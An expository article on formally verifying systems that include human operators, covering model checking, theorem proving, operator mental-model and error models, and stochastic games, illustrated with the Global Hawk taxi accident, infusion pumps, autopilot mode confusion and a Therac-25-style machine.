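# Formal verification of human-machine and human-robot interaction, from design-time proof to runtime monitoring

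## What it means to verify a system with a person in it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement, or to find a case in which it does not. It has been particularly successful in computer hardware. Researchers also apply it to systems that include a person. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people get dressed, lists earlier work on astronauts teamed with robots and on factory workers who take parts from a robot arm.

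*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) divides such a system into four parts: the human operator, the interface, the automation and the surrounding environment. They form a loop in which the person acts through the interface, the automation carries out the commands, the environment changes, and the interface shows the person some of that change. Accidents can start without any part breaking. A display may leave out a number the operator needs, or a software rule may be sensible in every situation except the one the operator has just created. An engineer who inspects only the software may find nothing wrong, and so may an instructor who assesses only the operator, so engineers have to verify the whole loop.

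### The Global Hawk accident

On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft then in flight testing for the US Air Force, landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. When the crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated until it could no longer make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) reports that the operator commanded a speed of 6 knots and the aircraft reached 155 knots (287 km/h).

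The 155-knot speed came from the mission plan. Planners program every portion of a Global Hawk flight in advance as a series of waypoints. Williams's 2006 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the speed to a rule in the planning software. Whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software set the speed between them to 155 knots, a descent speed. The developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ by that much, but two did, and the crew did not know that the plan contained that speed.

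*Innovative Development*, the RAND Corporation's history of the test programme, describes the rest of the chain of events. A temperature problem in the avionics bay forced an early return, which put the aircraft on a contingency plan. Heavy air traffic at the base then pushed it onto a secondary contingency plan, whose taxi commands nobody had validated. Planning each mission took weeks or months, and the test staff were working on five or more missions at once.

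Accounts describe the error differently. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported the Air Force's statement that the aircraft had been "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at 155 knots. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, blamed a software bug, but by 2006 the same author described the software as "performing as designed". The later description is more useful here. The rule made sense for an aircraft coming down to land, and the operator's command for one that had just landed. The two coincided only because of a temperature fault, a busy airfield and an unchecked branch of the plan.

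Two requirements would have covered the case. The first, which Williams recommended in 2004, is that the interface make the intended speed available to an operator who commands an aircraft to taxi. The second is that the automation cap the planned speed on every ground leg.

### What tests and simulations leave out

Engineers usually look for such problems with user studies and simulation. A user study measures what real operators do with an interface, including mistakes that no designer would have thought to model. Simulation replaces some or all of the people and equipment with programs, so analysts can run many more cases. With both methods, someone has to choose the cases. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) distinguishes simulation, which tests the system in a given set of scenarios, from formal analysis, which produces proofs that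 cover every environment in the model.

Tests can easily miss rare events. Suppose a dangerous combination occurs once in 1,000 sessions. A study of 50 sessions has a 95 per cent chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 50), and a run of 1,000 simulated sessions has a 37 per cent chance. These figures are optimistic because they treat each session as a random draw from real use. In practice, people design the sessions, and they cannot design one around a combination they have not thought of. Field trials have the same problem and cost more. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that a self-driving car would need billions of miles of realistic driving before anyone could have confidence in its safety statistics.

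### A light with two switches

A formal model replaces the sample with a complete description. It consists of states, each of which gives every variable a value, and transitions, the steps from one state to another. Bolton and colleagues use the example of a light and two switches. Each switch is Up or Down, a person can flip either one, and the light is on when exactly one switch is Up. If the light changes in the same step as the switch, the model has four states. Suppose both switches start Down.

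| State | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | Flip switch 1 | Flip switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD (start) | Down | Down | off | go to UD | go to DU |
| UD | Up | Down | on | go to DD | go to UU |
| DU | Down | Up | on | go to UU | go to DD |
| UU | Up | Up | off | go to DU | go to UD |

A path is an endless walk along the transitions, for example DD, UD, UU, DU, DD and round again. A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that a program can check it. For behaviour over time that language is usually a temporal logic, and three of its operators do most of the work:

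- "Always p", written G p, holds on a path if p is true in every state of it.
- "Eventually p", written F p, holds if p is true now or in some later state.
- "p until q", written p U q, holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true in every state before that point.

"The aircraft stands still until the operator has confirmed the taxi speed" is a requirement of the third kind. Under the usual definition of "until", the operator must also eventually confirm the speed, which can surprise people who read the word as ordinary English.

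Many paths lead out of a single state, so a specification must also indicate which ones it applies to. The letter A before an operator means "on all paths from here", and E means "on some path from here". AG p therefore requires p to hold in every state the system can reach, while EF p requires only that some path reach a state where p holds.

The requirement that the person can always get the light off is written AG EF (light is off). It means that from every state the system can reach, there is some way to reach a state with the light off. Model checking tests this by searching the states automatically and exhaustively, and for this formula the search can run backwards. The program first marks the states in which the light is off, DD and UU. It then marks any state with a transition into a marked one. UD and DU both lead to DD, so it marks them too. All four states are now marked, so the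 property holds.

Now take something a person might come to believe after a month in a room where nobody touches the second switch: whenever switch 1 is Up, the light is on. As a formula this is AG (switch 1 is Up ⇒ light is on). The search starts in DD, where switch 1 is Down and the claim asks for nothing. One flip leads to UD, where the light is on as claimed, or to DU, where switch 1 is still Down. A second flip can lead to UU. There switch 1 is Up and the light is off, so the property fails, and the model checker returns the route it took:

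DD → flip switch 1 → UD → flip switch 2 → UU

Such a route is a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. It is often more useful to a designer than the verdict, because it shows exactly how the rule is broken. A user study in which every participant used only switch 1 would have confirmed the false belief each time.

The difference between "all paths" and "some path" becomes sharper once the model gives the person a third option, waiting, which leaves the state unchanged. From DD, EF (light is on) still holds, since one flip is enough. AF (light is on), which requires the light to come on along every path, now fails because the person can wait forever, producing the endless path DD, DD, DD, and so on. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and without a deadline only an endless path can refute it. A finite sequence of steps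 is enough to refute a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens.

The analyst can reasonably add the assumption that anybody who wants light will flip a switch at some point, but the proof then covers only people who behave that way. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a review article, treats having to state such assumptions as a benefit of formal models, because engineers who write down what they assume about the human, the robot and the environment can see where the guarantee ends. Searching the model's states cannot show whether real people fit the assumptions, since that depends on the validity of the human model.

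### Too many states

Each part that an engineer adds to a model multiplies the number of states. A panel of n switches has 2ⁿ positions, so ten switches have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. This growth is called state explosion, and people contribute to it as much as machines do. The surveillance drone in Feng and colleagues' study has only 63 states, one for each waypoint, approach angle and road point on its map. Adding an operator whose workload varies and who tires as they complete more tasks brings the model to around 60,000 states. That is well within the 10¹⁰ states their software could handle, but their example had only one drone, one operator and six waypoints.

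Several techniques make it possible to check larger systems. Symbolic model checking represents the states compactly. Other methods skip parts of the search that cannot change the answer, for instance because two components are interchangeable. Continuous quantities such as speed and distance are harder to handle, and in 2013 Bolton and colleagues put the practical limit at about half a dozen continuous variables.

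Theorem proving avoids the enumeration. The analyst states axioms, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step from them to the conclusion. For example, suppose a panel has any number of switches and the light is on when an odd number of them are Up. Every flip changes the number of Up switches by one, so it switches the count between odd and even and therefore changes the light. This two-line argument holds for thirty switches as well as for two.

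*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean 4 in this way for a program that monitors a robot working beside a person and rates each moment as safe, warning, danger or emergency. One theorem is that an additional violation, such as excessive force, can never make the rating less severe. The proof does not depend on particular distance or force limits, so engineers can change the limits without redoing it.

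The drawback of theorem proving is that a person has to guide it by deciding which theorem to prove. Bolton and colleagues point out that a guided proof is therefore less likely to reveal behaviour the analyst had not anticipated. Unanticipated behaviour was the problem on the Global Hawk. A model checker has an advantage here because it will find an unforeseen route to a violation, provided the route exists in the model and the analyst has specified the requirement it violates.

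### Choice and chance

The light's table does not specify which switch the person will flip. This is called nondeterminism. The model allows more than one action without assigning probabilities, and the model checker has to consider every option. Nondeterminism suits an analyst who knows what people can do but not how often they do it.

If the analyst knows how often the person makes each choice, the model can include those probabilities. Suppose the person flips switch 1 with probability 0.9 and switch 2 with probability 0.1, independently at each step. The model is now a Markov chain, in which every state has a fixed probability distribution over the next state. The analyst can then calculate the probability of the false belief about switch 1. Two flips lead from DD to UU if the person uses both switches, in either order, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent.

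A Markov decision process (MDP) has decisions as well as chance. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and, for each action available in a state, a probability distribution over the next state. A Markov chain is the special case with one action per state. Suppose a controller can disable switch 2 before each flip, so that flipping it has no effect. A strategy is a rule that tells the controller which action to take after each history. The chance of reaching UU in two flips stays at 18 per cent under the strategy "never disable". It falls to 9 per cent under "disable switch 2 whenever switch 1 is Up", because the person can then reach UU only by flipping switch 2 first and switch 1 second. It is zero under "always disable", but the person can no longer use switch 2. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so a program can compute these chances for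 one strategy after another, or search directly for the best strategy.

An MDP has only one decision-maker, which is a problem when both the machine and the person have choices. If the analyst leaves the operator's choices open, the search for the best strategy will make them too, in whatever way best serves the machine's objective. Feng and colleagues avoid this by assigning probabilities to the operator's choices or, where they lack the data, by making the operator a second player in a stochastic game. Researchers disagree about what role to give the person. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), some model the human as an adversary to get a worst-case guarantee, and others as a collaborator or as an agent whose behaviour is uncertain. Some leave the person out of the model and have the robot respond to human feedback.

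### Design time and runtime

All the checks so far take place at design time, before anyone switches the system on. At that point, engineers have the software, the interface, the map and the safety limits. Training logs may also show how often operators chose each option in the past. But engineers do not know which operator will be on duty or what that operator will choose, so a design-time guarantee has to cover every path in the model.

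At runtime the system follows one path, and sensors can measure where it is on that path. Rashid's monitor keeps the values engineers fix in advance separate from those that change during operation. One record holds the fixed values: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum velocity and a maximum force. A second holds changing values, such as the current distance between person and robot, the robot's velocity, the force between them and whether an emergency signal is active.

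Runtime checking uses facts that were unavailable at design time, but it covers only what has happened so far in a single execution. A runtime monitor can detect the violation of a safety property as soon as it occurs. It can never confirm that a property will always hold, because the next step may violate it, and it can never refute that something will eventually happen unless the requirement sets a deadline. Engineers often write runtime requirements in signal temporal logic because it supports explicit time limits and works on measured quantities such as distance.

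*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* ranks the available methods by how exhaustive they are. Synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from its specification, comes first, followed by design-time verification, runtime monitoring and testing. Methods lower on the list can typically handle more complex systems more realistically, and the article recommends combining methods.

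The Global Hawk case shows what checking a plan before flight and monitoring the aircraft in operation could each have caught. Before the flight, nobody could know that the aircraft would end up on its secondary contingency plan. But the plan was in the files, so an exhaustive check of the ground legs in every branch would have found the 155-knot speed, provided that someone had specified a taxi speed limit. On the runway, a monitor that compared ground speed with the same limit would have needed no knowledge of waypoints or altitude rules, but it would have raised the alarm only once the aircraft was already moving too fast, with a turn ahead of it.

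## Model checking interfaces, operator tasks and operator errors

Checking the Global Hawk's mission plan would not have required a model of the crew. Many other failures depend on what an operator sees, believes or does next, so finding them requires modeling some aspect of the operator. An analyst can model the interface alone, or add the operator's beliefs about the machine, the procedure the operator follows, or the reasoning behind each action. Each addition lets a model checker find failures that a simpler model would miss, but it also adds an assumption about people and usually makes the model harder to build.

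### The interface alone

An interface model is a state machine, like the light with two switches. Its states are the device's screens and settings, and its transitions are button presses and automatic changes. The person appears only as someone who may press any available button at any time.

With no operator in the model, the analyst has to express good design as properties of the interface itself. Bolton and colleagues, in their 2013 review, describe four groups of properties that the researchers José Campos and Michael Harrison identified:

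- Reachability: the interface can get to a particular state.
- Visibility: an action eventually produces feedback that the user can see.
- Task-related properties: the interface supports something people need to do with it, usually reaching a state that represents their goal.
- Reliability: the interface behaves in other ways that support safe use.

Each group has formula templates that the analyst fills in with the names of states and buttons. Researchers have checked such properties in dialog boxes, autopilot controls and the air-conditioning panel of a Toyota Corolla.

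Campos and Harrison's best-known reachability check concerns a syringe pump, which delivers a drug from a syringe according to a prescription that someone enters with buttons and a small screen. Their model had 54 interface states. For each pair of states X and Y they generated the formula

AG (interface is in X ⇒ EF (interface is in Y))

This means that there is always a way to get from X to Y. If each direction counts separately, 54 states give 54 × 53 = 2,862 formulas. All of them held, so no combination of button presses can make any of the pump's screens permanently unreachable.

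This guarantee is useful but weak, because EF means only that a path exists. The path might take thirty button presses, and a nurse might have no way of guessing it. A failed check would also have needed interpretation, because a device that locks itself permanently after detecting a fault would fail for a good reason. A usability expert therefore has to judge whether each violation is a defect.

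Other interface checks look for conditions that lead to mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about what the automation is doing. Nancy Leveson and her co-workers listed such conditions, including commands with unintended side effects, modes that change without a direct command, inconsistent behaviour and missing feedback.

Campos and Harrison (2011), in *Modelling and analysing the interactive behaviour of an infusion pump*, were interested in hospitals that have to choose between similar pumps. The differences between competing devices can affect safety, but Campos and Harrison point out that manuals, demonstrations and trial use do not make their consequences clear. They built their model from a manual and a simulation of the device. They identified three messages on the top line of the display that indicate that the pump is delivering medication, and checked this formula:

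AG (pump is infusing ⇔ top line shows message 1, message 2 or message 3)

The double arrow means that the pump must be infusing whenever one of the messages is showing, and that one of the messages must be showing whenever the pump is infusing. The second condition failed the check. In the counterexample, someone presses a function key during an infusion and a different message replaces the top line, which then no longer shows that the pump is still delivering the drug.

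The counterexample shows that the display can hide the pump's state. An interface model cannot show whether this would mislead an operator, because it does not represent what operators believe. The nurse who pressed the key knows that the pump was infusing a second ago, but a colleague who arrives five minutes later may not.

Later work on infusion pumps strengthened the proofs but did not add a model of the operator. In *Automated theorem proving for the systematic analysis of an infusion pump*, Harrison, Masci and colleagues (2014) turned a model-checking model and its formulas into a theory and theorems for a proof assistant. They argue that this lets analysts explore design features that model checking would not reveal. In a related paper, Harrison, Masci and colleagues (2017) proved that a pump model meets a set of user-related requirements from the US Food and Drug Administration, so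 that a regulator could use the proof as evidence.

### What the operator believes

To find mode confusion itself, the analyst needs a second state machine for the operator's mental model, or understanding of how the automation works. The model checker runs the two machines together and searches for a sequence of events after which they diverge (Rushby, 2002, *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*). *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) deals with airline cockpits, where mode confusion had played a part in several crashes. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar comparison and applied it to an autopilot, a cruise control and an automatic landing system.

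An operator's mental model is normally simpler than the machine, so its states cannot match the machine's one to one. The analyst specifies which automation states are compatible with each belief, and any incompatible pair counts as a mismatch.

Rushby's main example was the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. A pilot who wants to climb to an assigned altitude selects a pitch mode, such as one that holds a particular vertical speed, and arms altitude capture. As the aircraft approaches the altitude, the autopilot is supposed to change modes by itself and level off. Campos and Harrison (2001), in *Model Checking Interactor Specifications*, recount one set of realistic flight simulations that Everett Palmer reported in 1995, in which an automatic mode change led to a pilot action that cancelled the planned climb.

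A simplified autopilot is enough to show how the search finds a case like this. Suppose it has four modes:

- Armed climb: the aircraft is climbing and will stop at the assigned altitude.
- Capture: the aircraft is close to the altitude and is levelling off.
- Hold: the aircraft is flying level at the altitude.
- Free climb: the aircraft is climbing with no altitude to stop at.

The pilot sets the vertical speed with a dial. During an armed climb, turning the dial changes only the speed. During capture or hold, turning it also discards the assigned altitude and puts the autopilot into free climb. The pilot's mental model has only two states, "will stop at the altitude" and "will not stop", and in this model turning the dial never switches between them.

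| Event | Automation | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The crew arms the capture function | Armed climb | Will stop |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | Will stop |
| The pilot turns the dial to climb more gently | Free climb | Will stop |

The last row shows a mismatch, because the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at its assigned altitude, but it will keep climbing, possibly into another aircraft's airspace. The same turn of the dial a few seconds earlier would have been harmless, so a simulator session could easily miss the problem. A model checker can catch it because it tries the dial in every mode.

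According to Bolton and colleagues' review, Rushby's group and Bettina Buth used different model checkers to reproduce the conditions that can lead to altitude violations in this way. Their models were small and left out the physics of flight. Rushby and others later used a model checker that can handle continuous quantities and found a known problem in the speed protection of an older version of the Airbus A320. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with simulation for the same purpose.

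An analyst can also look for the smallest mental model that never diverges from the machine, rather than check a given one. In Heymann and Degani's method, the analyst first groups the machine's states by what the operator must be able to tell apart. An algorithm then merges states within each group wherever merging creates no inconsistency.

In the example, armed climb, capture and hold belong to one group because the aircraft will end up at the altitude in all three, and free climb forms its own group. Armed climb and capture cannot merge, because turning the dial is safe in one and discards the altitude in the other. Capture and hold can merge, since the dial has the same effect in both. The reduced model has three states, one more than the pilot's mental model. It also serves as a specification for the display, which must let the pilot distinguish the three states. Sébastien Combéfis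 and Charles Pecheur later automated the reduction so that the analyst no longer has to supply the groups.

All this assumes that the operator's understanding resembles a state machine. The psychologist Donald Norman observed that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run", and have no firm boundaries. People also simplify them to save mental effort. If Norman is right, a proof that a three-state model never diverges from the autopilot gives little assurance about a pilot who tracks only two of those states when busy.

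Researchers have answered this in two ways. One is to make the modelled knowledge imperfect on purpose. Denis Javaux started with everything an operator needs to know, then applied a theory of how people learn without instruction, so that the parts operators seldom use decayed. The decayed knowledge produced mode confusion in an autopilot under rare conditions, as one would expect. The other is to claim less for the mental model. Rushby suggests taking it from human factors experts or training materials, and argues that most reported automation surprises come from poor design rather than one operator's peculiar beliefs. On this view, if the model taught in training differs from the machine, many operators are at risk, whatever each of them believes. A mismatch is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety.

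Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau modelled a different kind of knowledge, what people know about how to get things done. Suppose Alice, who knows how to put a call on hold, is talking to Bob on a telephone with call waiting. She realises that he needs help, puts him on hold and calls the emergency number. She then tries to put the emergency operator on hold so that she can pass the advice on to Bob, but she can't, because a feature of the telephone stops callers from putting emergency numbers on hold. This problem can arise even if Alice has no idea how the telephone exchange works. A model checker can find such cases by looking for states in which the system blocks a procedure that the user expects to work.

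### What the operator does

An interface model lets the person use any control at any time, which is a problem when the requirement concerns the safety of the whole system. A pilot can always crash an aircraft, so a model checker that considers every possible pilot action will always find a crash. It may also search mostly through button sequences that nobody would use. The analyst can avoid both problems by modelling the operator's procedure.

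Human factors engineers already record procedures in task analyses, which break a goal into activities and each activity into single actions. The Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) is a language that gives these descriptions an exact mathematical meaning. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011) describe it in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*. An activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. One of nine operators specifies how many of its parts the person performs and when, such as all of them in order, exactly one, or any number including none.

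Every activity and action is a small state machine with the states Ready, Executing and Done. An activity goes from Ready to Executing when its place in the task allows it to start, its precondition is true and its finishing condition is not yet true. It becomes Done once its parts have finished and its finishing condition is true. A program translates the whole task into the model checker's input language. The translated task runs alongside models of the interface, the automation, the environment and the operator's goal, and the modelled operator can do only what the task permits in the current situation.

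Their example is a car with a simple cruise control. The car approaches a traffic light through seven distance intervals, and about halfway along another car may merge from a ramp. The driver has a desired speed and three activities: driving at that speed, avoiding merging traffic and responding to the light. The requirement is that the car never reaches the intersection still moving while the light is red:

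AG not (car is at the intersection and light is red and car is not stopped)

The check failed. The counterexample has four main steps:

1. The driver reaches the desired speed, switches on the cruise control and takes their foot off the accelerator.
2. Another car starts to merge, and the driver accelerates to get ahead of it.
3. The traffic light changes, and the driver releases the accelerator to roll to a stop.
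4. The car slows down to the cruise speed and then holds it, so it enters the intersection on a red light.

The driver follows the task correctly throughout. The task lets a driver keep rolling towards the light if the car has just slowed down, as it has after step 3. But the modelled driver has no memory of switching on the cruise control. This car shows that the cruise control is on only by holding its speed when nobody is pressing the accelerator, and step 2 removed that sign.

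Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass then added an indicator light to the dashboard and changed the task so that the driver checks the light before trying to roll to a stop. With both changes, the requirement held. The proof depends on the task change as well as the light, since a driver who never looks at the light is in the same position as before.

Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed the fault if they had modelled the driver's memory, because a driver who remembered the cruise control would have switched it off. Real drivers do forget, and the model without memory allowed for that, so adding detail to a human model can hide faults. Other omissions make the modelled person too capable. EOFM assumes that the operator notices all the information available at any moment, so the analysis cannot find accidents caused by an operator looking the wrong way.

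Adding a task model can make the search easier because it rules out behaviour that the procedure does not allow. In *Formally verifying human-automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) modelled a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication, first with an unconstrained operator and then with a task model. Their first models were too large for the model checker, and they had to revise them several times. Adding a model of the normal programming procedure helped reduce the complexity, although verification took longer.

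The analyst still has to think of the right requirement. Bolton, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Human-Automation Interaction with Specification Properties Generated from Task Analytic Models*, reduce this dependence by generating requirements from a model of the task. Their program checks that every activity can start and can finish in at least some circumstances, that any activity the operator starts will eventually finish, and that the system never reaches a state from which the operator can never perform another task. A violation of the last requirement may mean that nobody wrote a procedure for one of the machine's states.

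The temporal logic can describe only what is true on all paths. To check that an activity can start, the program therefore asserts that it never starts and uses the model checker to look for a counterexample, which would be a sequence of steps in which the activity does start. If the model checker confirms the assertion, part of the procedure is unusable.

### Adding mistakes to the procedure

A proof that uses only the correct procedure covers only operators who follow it. Analysts could add errors by hand, but only the ones they had already thought of. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) use a program to insert errors automatically.

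The method uses a classification by Erik Hollnagel that sorts errors by their visible form rather than by their cause. The program replaces each action in the task with a small structure that lets the modelled person do the correct action, skip it, repeat it, or do any other action the interface offers. Each error adds one to a counter, and once the counter reaches a maximum set by the analyst, only correct actions remain. Without a maximum, the modelled person could eventually do anything, and the task model would serve no purpose. The method leaves out actions that come too early or too late, because its models have no clock.

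They tested it on a model of a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an x-ray mode for deeper treatment. The x-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times greater, and a spreader has to be in the beam's path to weaken the radiation and distribute it evenly. The requirement is that the beam never fires at x-ray power with the spreader out of place.

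| Errors allowed | Machine | Does the requirement hold? | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Yes | 1,648 | 0.90 s |
| 1 | Original | No | not reported | 44.11 s |
| 1 | Redesigned | Yes | 114,708 | 47.06 s |

The violation begins when an operator who wants the electron beam presses X, for x-ray, instead of E. The machine sets the beam to x-ray power and moves the spreader into place. The operator sees the wrong treatment data, goes back and presses E. The spreader moves out immediately, but the power takes time to change. The operator confirms the data, the display shows that the beam is ready, and the operator fires it while it is still at x-ray power, with no spreader in place.

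After the first key press, the operator does everything correctly, including recovering from the mistake. Testers who tested only the wrong key press, or only the electron treatment, would have seen the machine behave properly. The redesign keeps the beam from becoming ready until the power matches the selected mode. With that change, the requirement held for up to four errors.

Bolton and colleagues also checked the original machine with one error allowed, but excluded any path on which the operator presses X instead of E. The requirement then held. In this model, therefore, that slip is the only single error that can lead to an overdose, whereas a counterexample alone would show only that it is one such error.

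In benchmark tests of the method, both the number of states and the running time grew roughly exponentially with the maximum number of errors allowed. Checking one very simple task, with two correct actions, 16 available actions and up to eight errors, needed more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. The paper recommends starting with a limit of one error and raising it as far as the machine allows.

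*Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, by Bolton and Bass, presents a separate method that generates errors in which the operator misapplies the conditions governing an activity, as people do when their attention slips. This method found a problem in the pain medication pump. Neither method could find the problem the other found, so neither is complete on its own.

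*A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, 2019) combined the two. Its program keeps the task's structure and adds wrong transitions between an activity's Ready, Executing and Done states. The operator can start an activity at the wrong time, skip it, restart it or delay it, and can also enter or remember a wrong value. A single error can skip a whole activity, whereas the 2012 method had to skip its actions one by one.

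With one error allowed, the new method found both of the earlier problems, visiting 702,048 states of the radiation machine's model in 2.71 seconds. This can't be fairly compared with the 44 seconds in 2012, because the later computer had 12 processor cores and eight times as much memory. The growth rate is better evidence, since states and running time grew approximately linearly in three test tasks with between 0 and 16 errors. Large models are still slow to check. Proving that the redesigned pain pump was safe against a single error took almost three hours and nearly 1.2 billion states.

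The largest application was a procedure for the crew of an Apache attack helicopter. The pilot flies to a location, identifies a target, reads the location over the radio to get clearance, and fires. In the model, targets below a border are friendly, and the requirement is that the pilot never fires at them. This requirement held when the pilot followed the procedure exactly. Bolton and colleagues then allowed errors at one activity or action at a time, in 56 runs that took 34 hours and visited about 3.26 billion states. They found 39 different errors that could lead to friendly fire.

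The 39 runs that found a violation took a little over eight minutes in total. Almost all of the 34 hours of running time went into runs in which the model checker had to check every possibility. Someone who mainly wants to find flaws can therefore learn a great deal from a model that is too large to verify completely.

Six of the 39 errors belong to one pattern, in which the pilot remembers the wrong location, gets clearance for it and fires at the target in front of the helicopter. Real friendly-fire incidents involving Apaches have followed this pattern, which is good evidence that the method can find realistic failures. The other patterns are plausible but do not appear in the accident reports, and the researchers had no helicopter to test them on.

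A list of 39 errors also doesn't show a designer which to fix first, because the method treats a momentary lapse of memory and firing without any clearance as equally possible. Bolton's *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering* describes a 2017 response in which Xi Zheng and colleagues used a standard technique to estimate how often people make errors, added the estimates to a probabilistic model, and applied the combination to the way a community pharmacy dispenses prescriptions.

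### Why the operator makes a mistake

A program that generates operator errors can skip any action, so the designer cannot learn from a generated error why a real person would skip that action. A cognitive model describes how the person decides what to do, and errors follow from that decision process.

Paul Curzon, Ann Blandford and their colleagues based their work on programmable user models, which represent a person as a set of goals, a set of possible actions and rules that connect them. In their analysis of a cash machine, described in a review by Bolton and colleagues, the customer's main goal is to get cash, and the secondary goals are to get the card back and to get a receipt. The rules cover how the customer chooses a goal, selects and performs an action, reacts to prompts from the machine, and stops. The customer may stop as soon as the main goal is complete.

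The researchers used a theorem prover to check whether a customer could finish with the machine before achieving all of their goals. They found that this could happen on a machine that dispenses the cash before returning the card. The customer takes the money, sees no reason to stay, and leaves the card in the slot. Psychologists call this a post-completion error, because the person forgets a step that comes after the main goal.

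The redesigned machine dispenses the cash only after the customer has taken the card. Curzon and colleagues proved that this design prevents the earlier error of leaving the card behind. The customer follows the same rules as before and is just as ready to leave when the money appears, but has already taken the card by then. The proof covers only that error, and customers could still leave without the receipt if the machine printed it last.

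An error generator could also produce the error of leaving the card behind, but it could do so on either machine, because it can skip taking the card wherever that step comes in the procedure. The cognitive model explains why the order matters, so it supports a general design rule that the step people forget should come before the step that achieves their goal.

Later versions of the model account for how noticeable a prompt is and how much the person has to keep in mind. Others represent habit, impatience and carefulness, or compare novices with experts. A model of air traffic controllers has four stages: scanning the display, classifying what it shows, deciding and acting. Analysts can use its formulas to trace a missed conflict between two aircraft to a failure at a particular stage, but the model applies only to that job.

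Cognitive models are limited to the mechanisms their developers write into them. The cash machine's customer forgets the card because of the rule about stopping, and without that rule the search would have found no error. Such models are also hard to build. Wang and Pinto consider models of people considerably harder to develop than models of machines or their surroundings, because human behaviour has psychological, neurological and social aspects that are hard to describe formally. Bolton and colleagues noted in 2013 that no study had compared cognitive models with task models on the same system, and their 2019 paper still listed a comparison between cognitive models and its own error generator as future work.

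## Stochastic games between an operator and a machine

The checks in the previous section treat the machine's responses as fixed, and the model checker searches for operator actions that lead to a bad outcome. A stochastic two-player game leaves the machine's decisions open as well. The analyst states the requirement, and a program works out which decisions the machine should make so that the requirement holds whatever the operator does.

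### Solving a game

A game has the same parts as an MDP, except that its set of states S is divided into S₁, where the machine chooses the action, and S₂, where the person chooses it. For each state s and each action a available in s, δ(s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state.

If S₂ is empty, the game is an MDP. After every choice by either player, the next state is drawn at random according to δ, so this model has no separate chance states.

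Each player has a strategy that chooses an action, possibly at random, after each history that ends in one of that player's states. Fixing both strategies turns the game into a Markov chain. The machine's strategy is winning if the requirement holds in the resulting chain for every strategy the person could use.

Suppose the requirement is to reach a goal state with at least some probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, give the standard method, value iteration. It computes a number xₖ(s) for each state s, round by round:

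- xₖ(s) = 1 in every round, if s is a goal state
- x₀(s) = 0, if s is any other state
- xₖ(s) = max over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), if the machine chooses in s
- xₖ(s) = min over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), if the person chooses in s

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, so it is the expected value of the previous round's numbers. After k rounds, xₖ(s) is the highest probability the machine can guarantee of reaching the goal from s within k steps. As k grows, the numbers rise towards the value of the game.

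A game with four states, Junction, Handover, Base and Lost, illustrates this. A drone has to return to its base. At Junction, the machine can either take a shortcut, which reaches the base with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses the drone, or hand the decision to the operator. At Handover, the operator chooses between two roads. The valley road reaches the base with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses the drone. The coast road reaches the base with probability 0.5, and otherwise bad weather turns the drone back to Junction. Base always has value 1 and Lost always has value 0.

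| Round | Junction (machine: shortcut or hand over) | Handover (operator: valley or coast) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | max(0.5, 0) = 0.5 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5 |
| 2 | max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7 |
| 3 | max(0.5, 0.7) = 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the value of the game is 0.7 and the machine's best strategy is to hand over. The shortcut looked better in the first round because the drone cannot get home through the operator in a single step. The worst operator's choice also changes. Sending the drone along the coast does the most harm if time is about to run out, but with more time the drone comes back and tries again.

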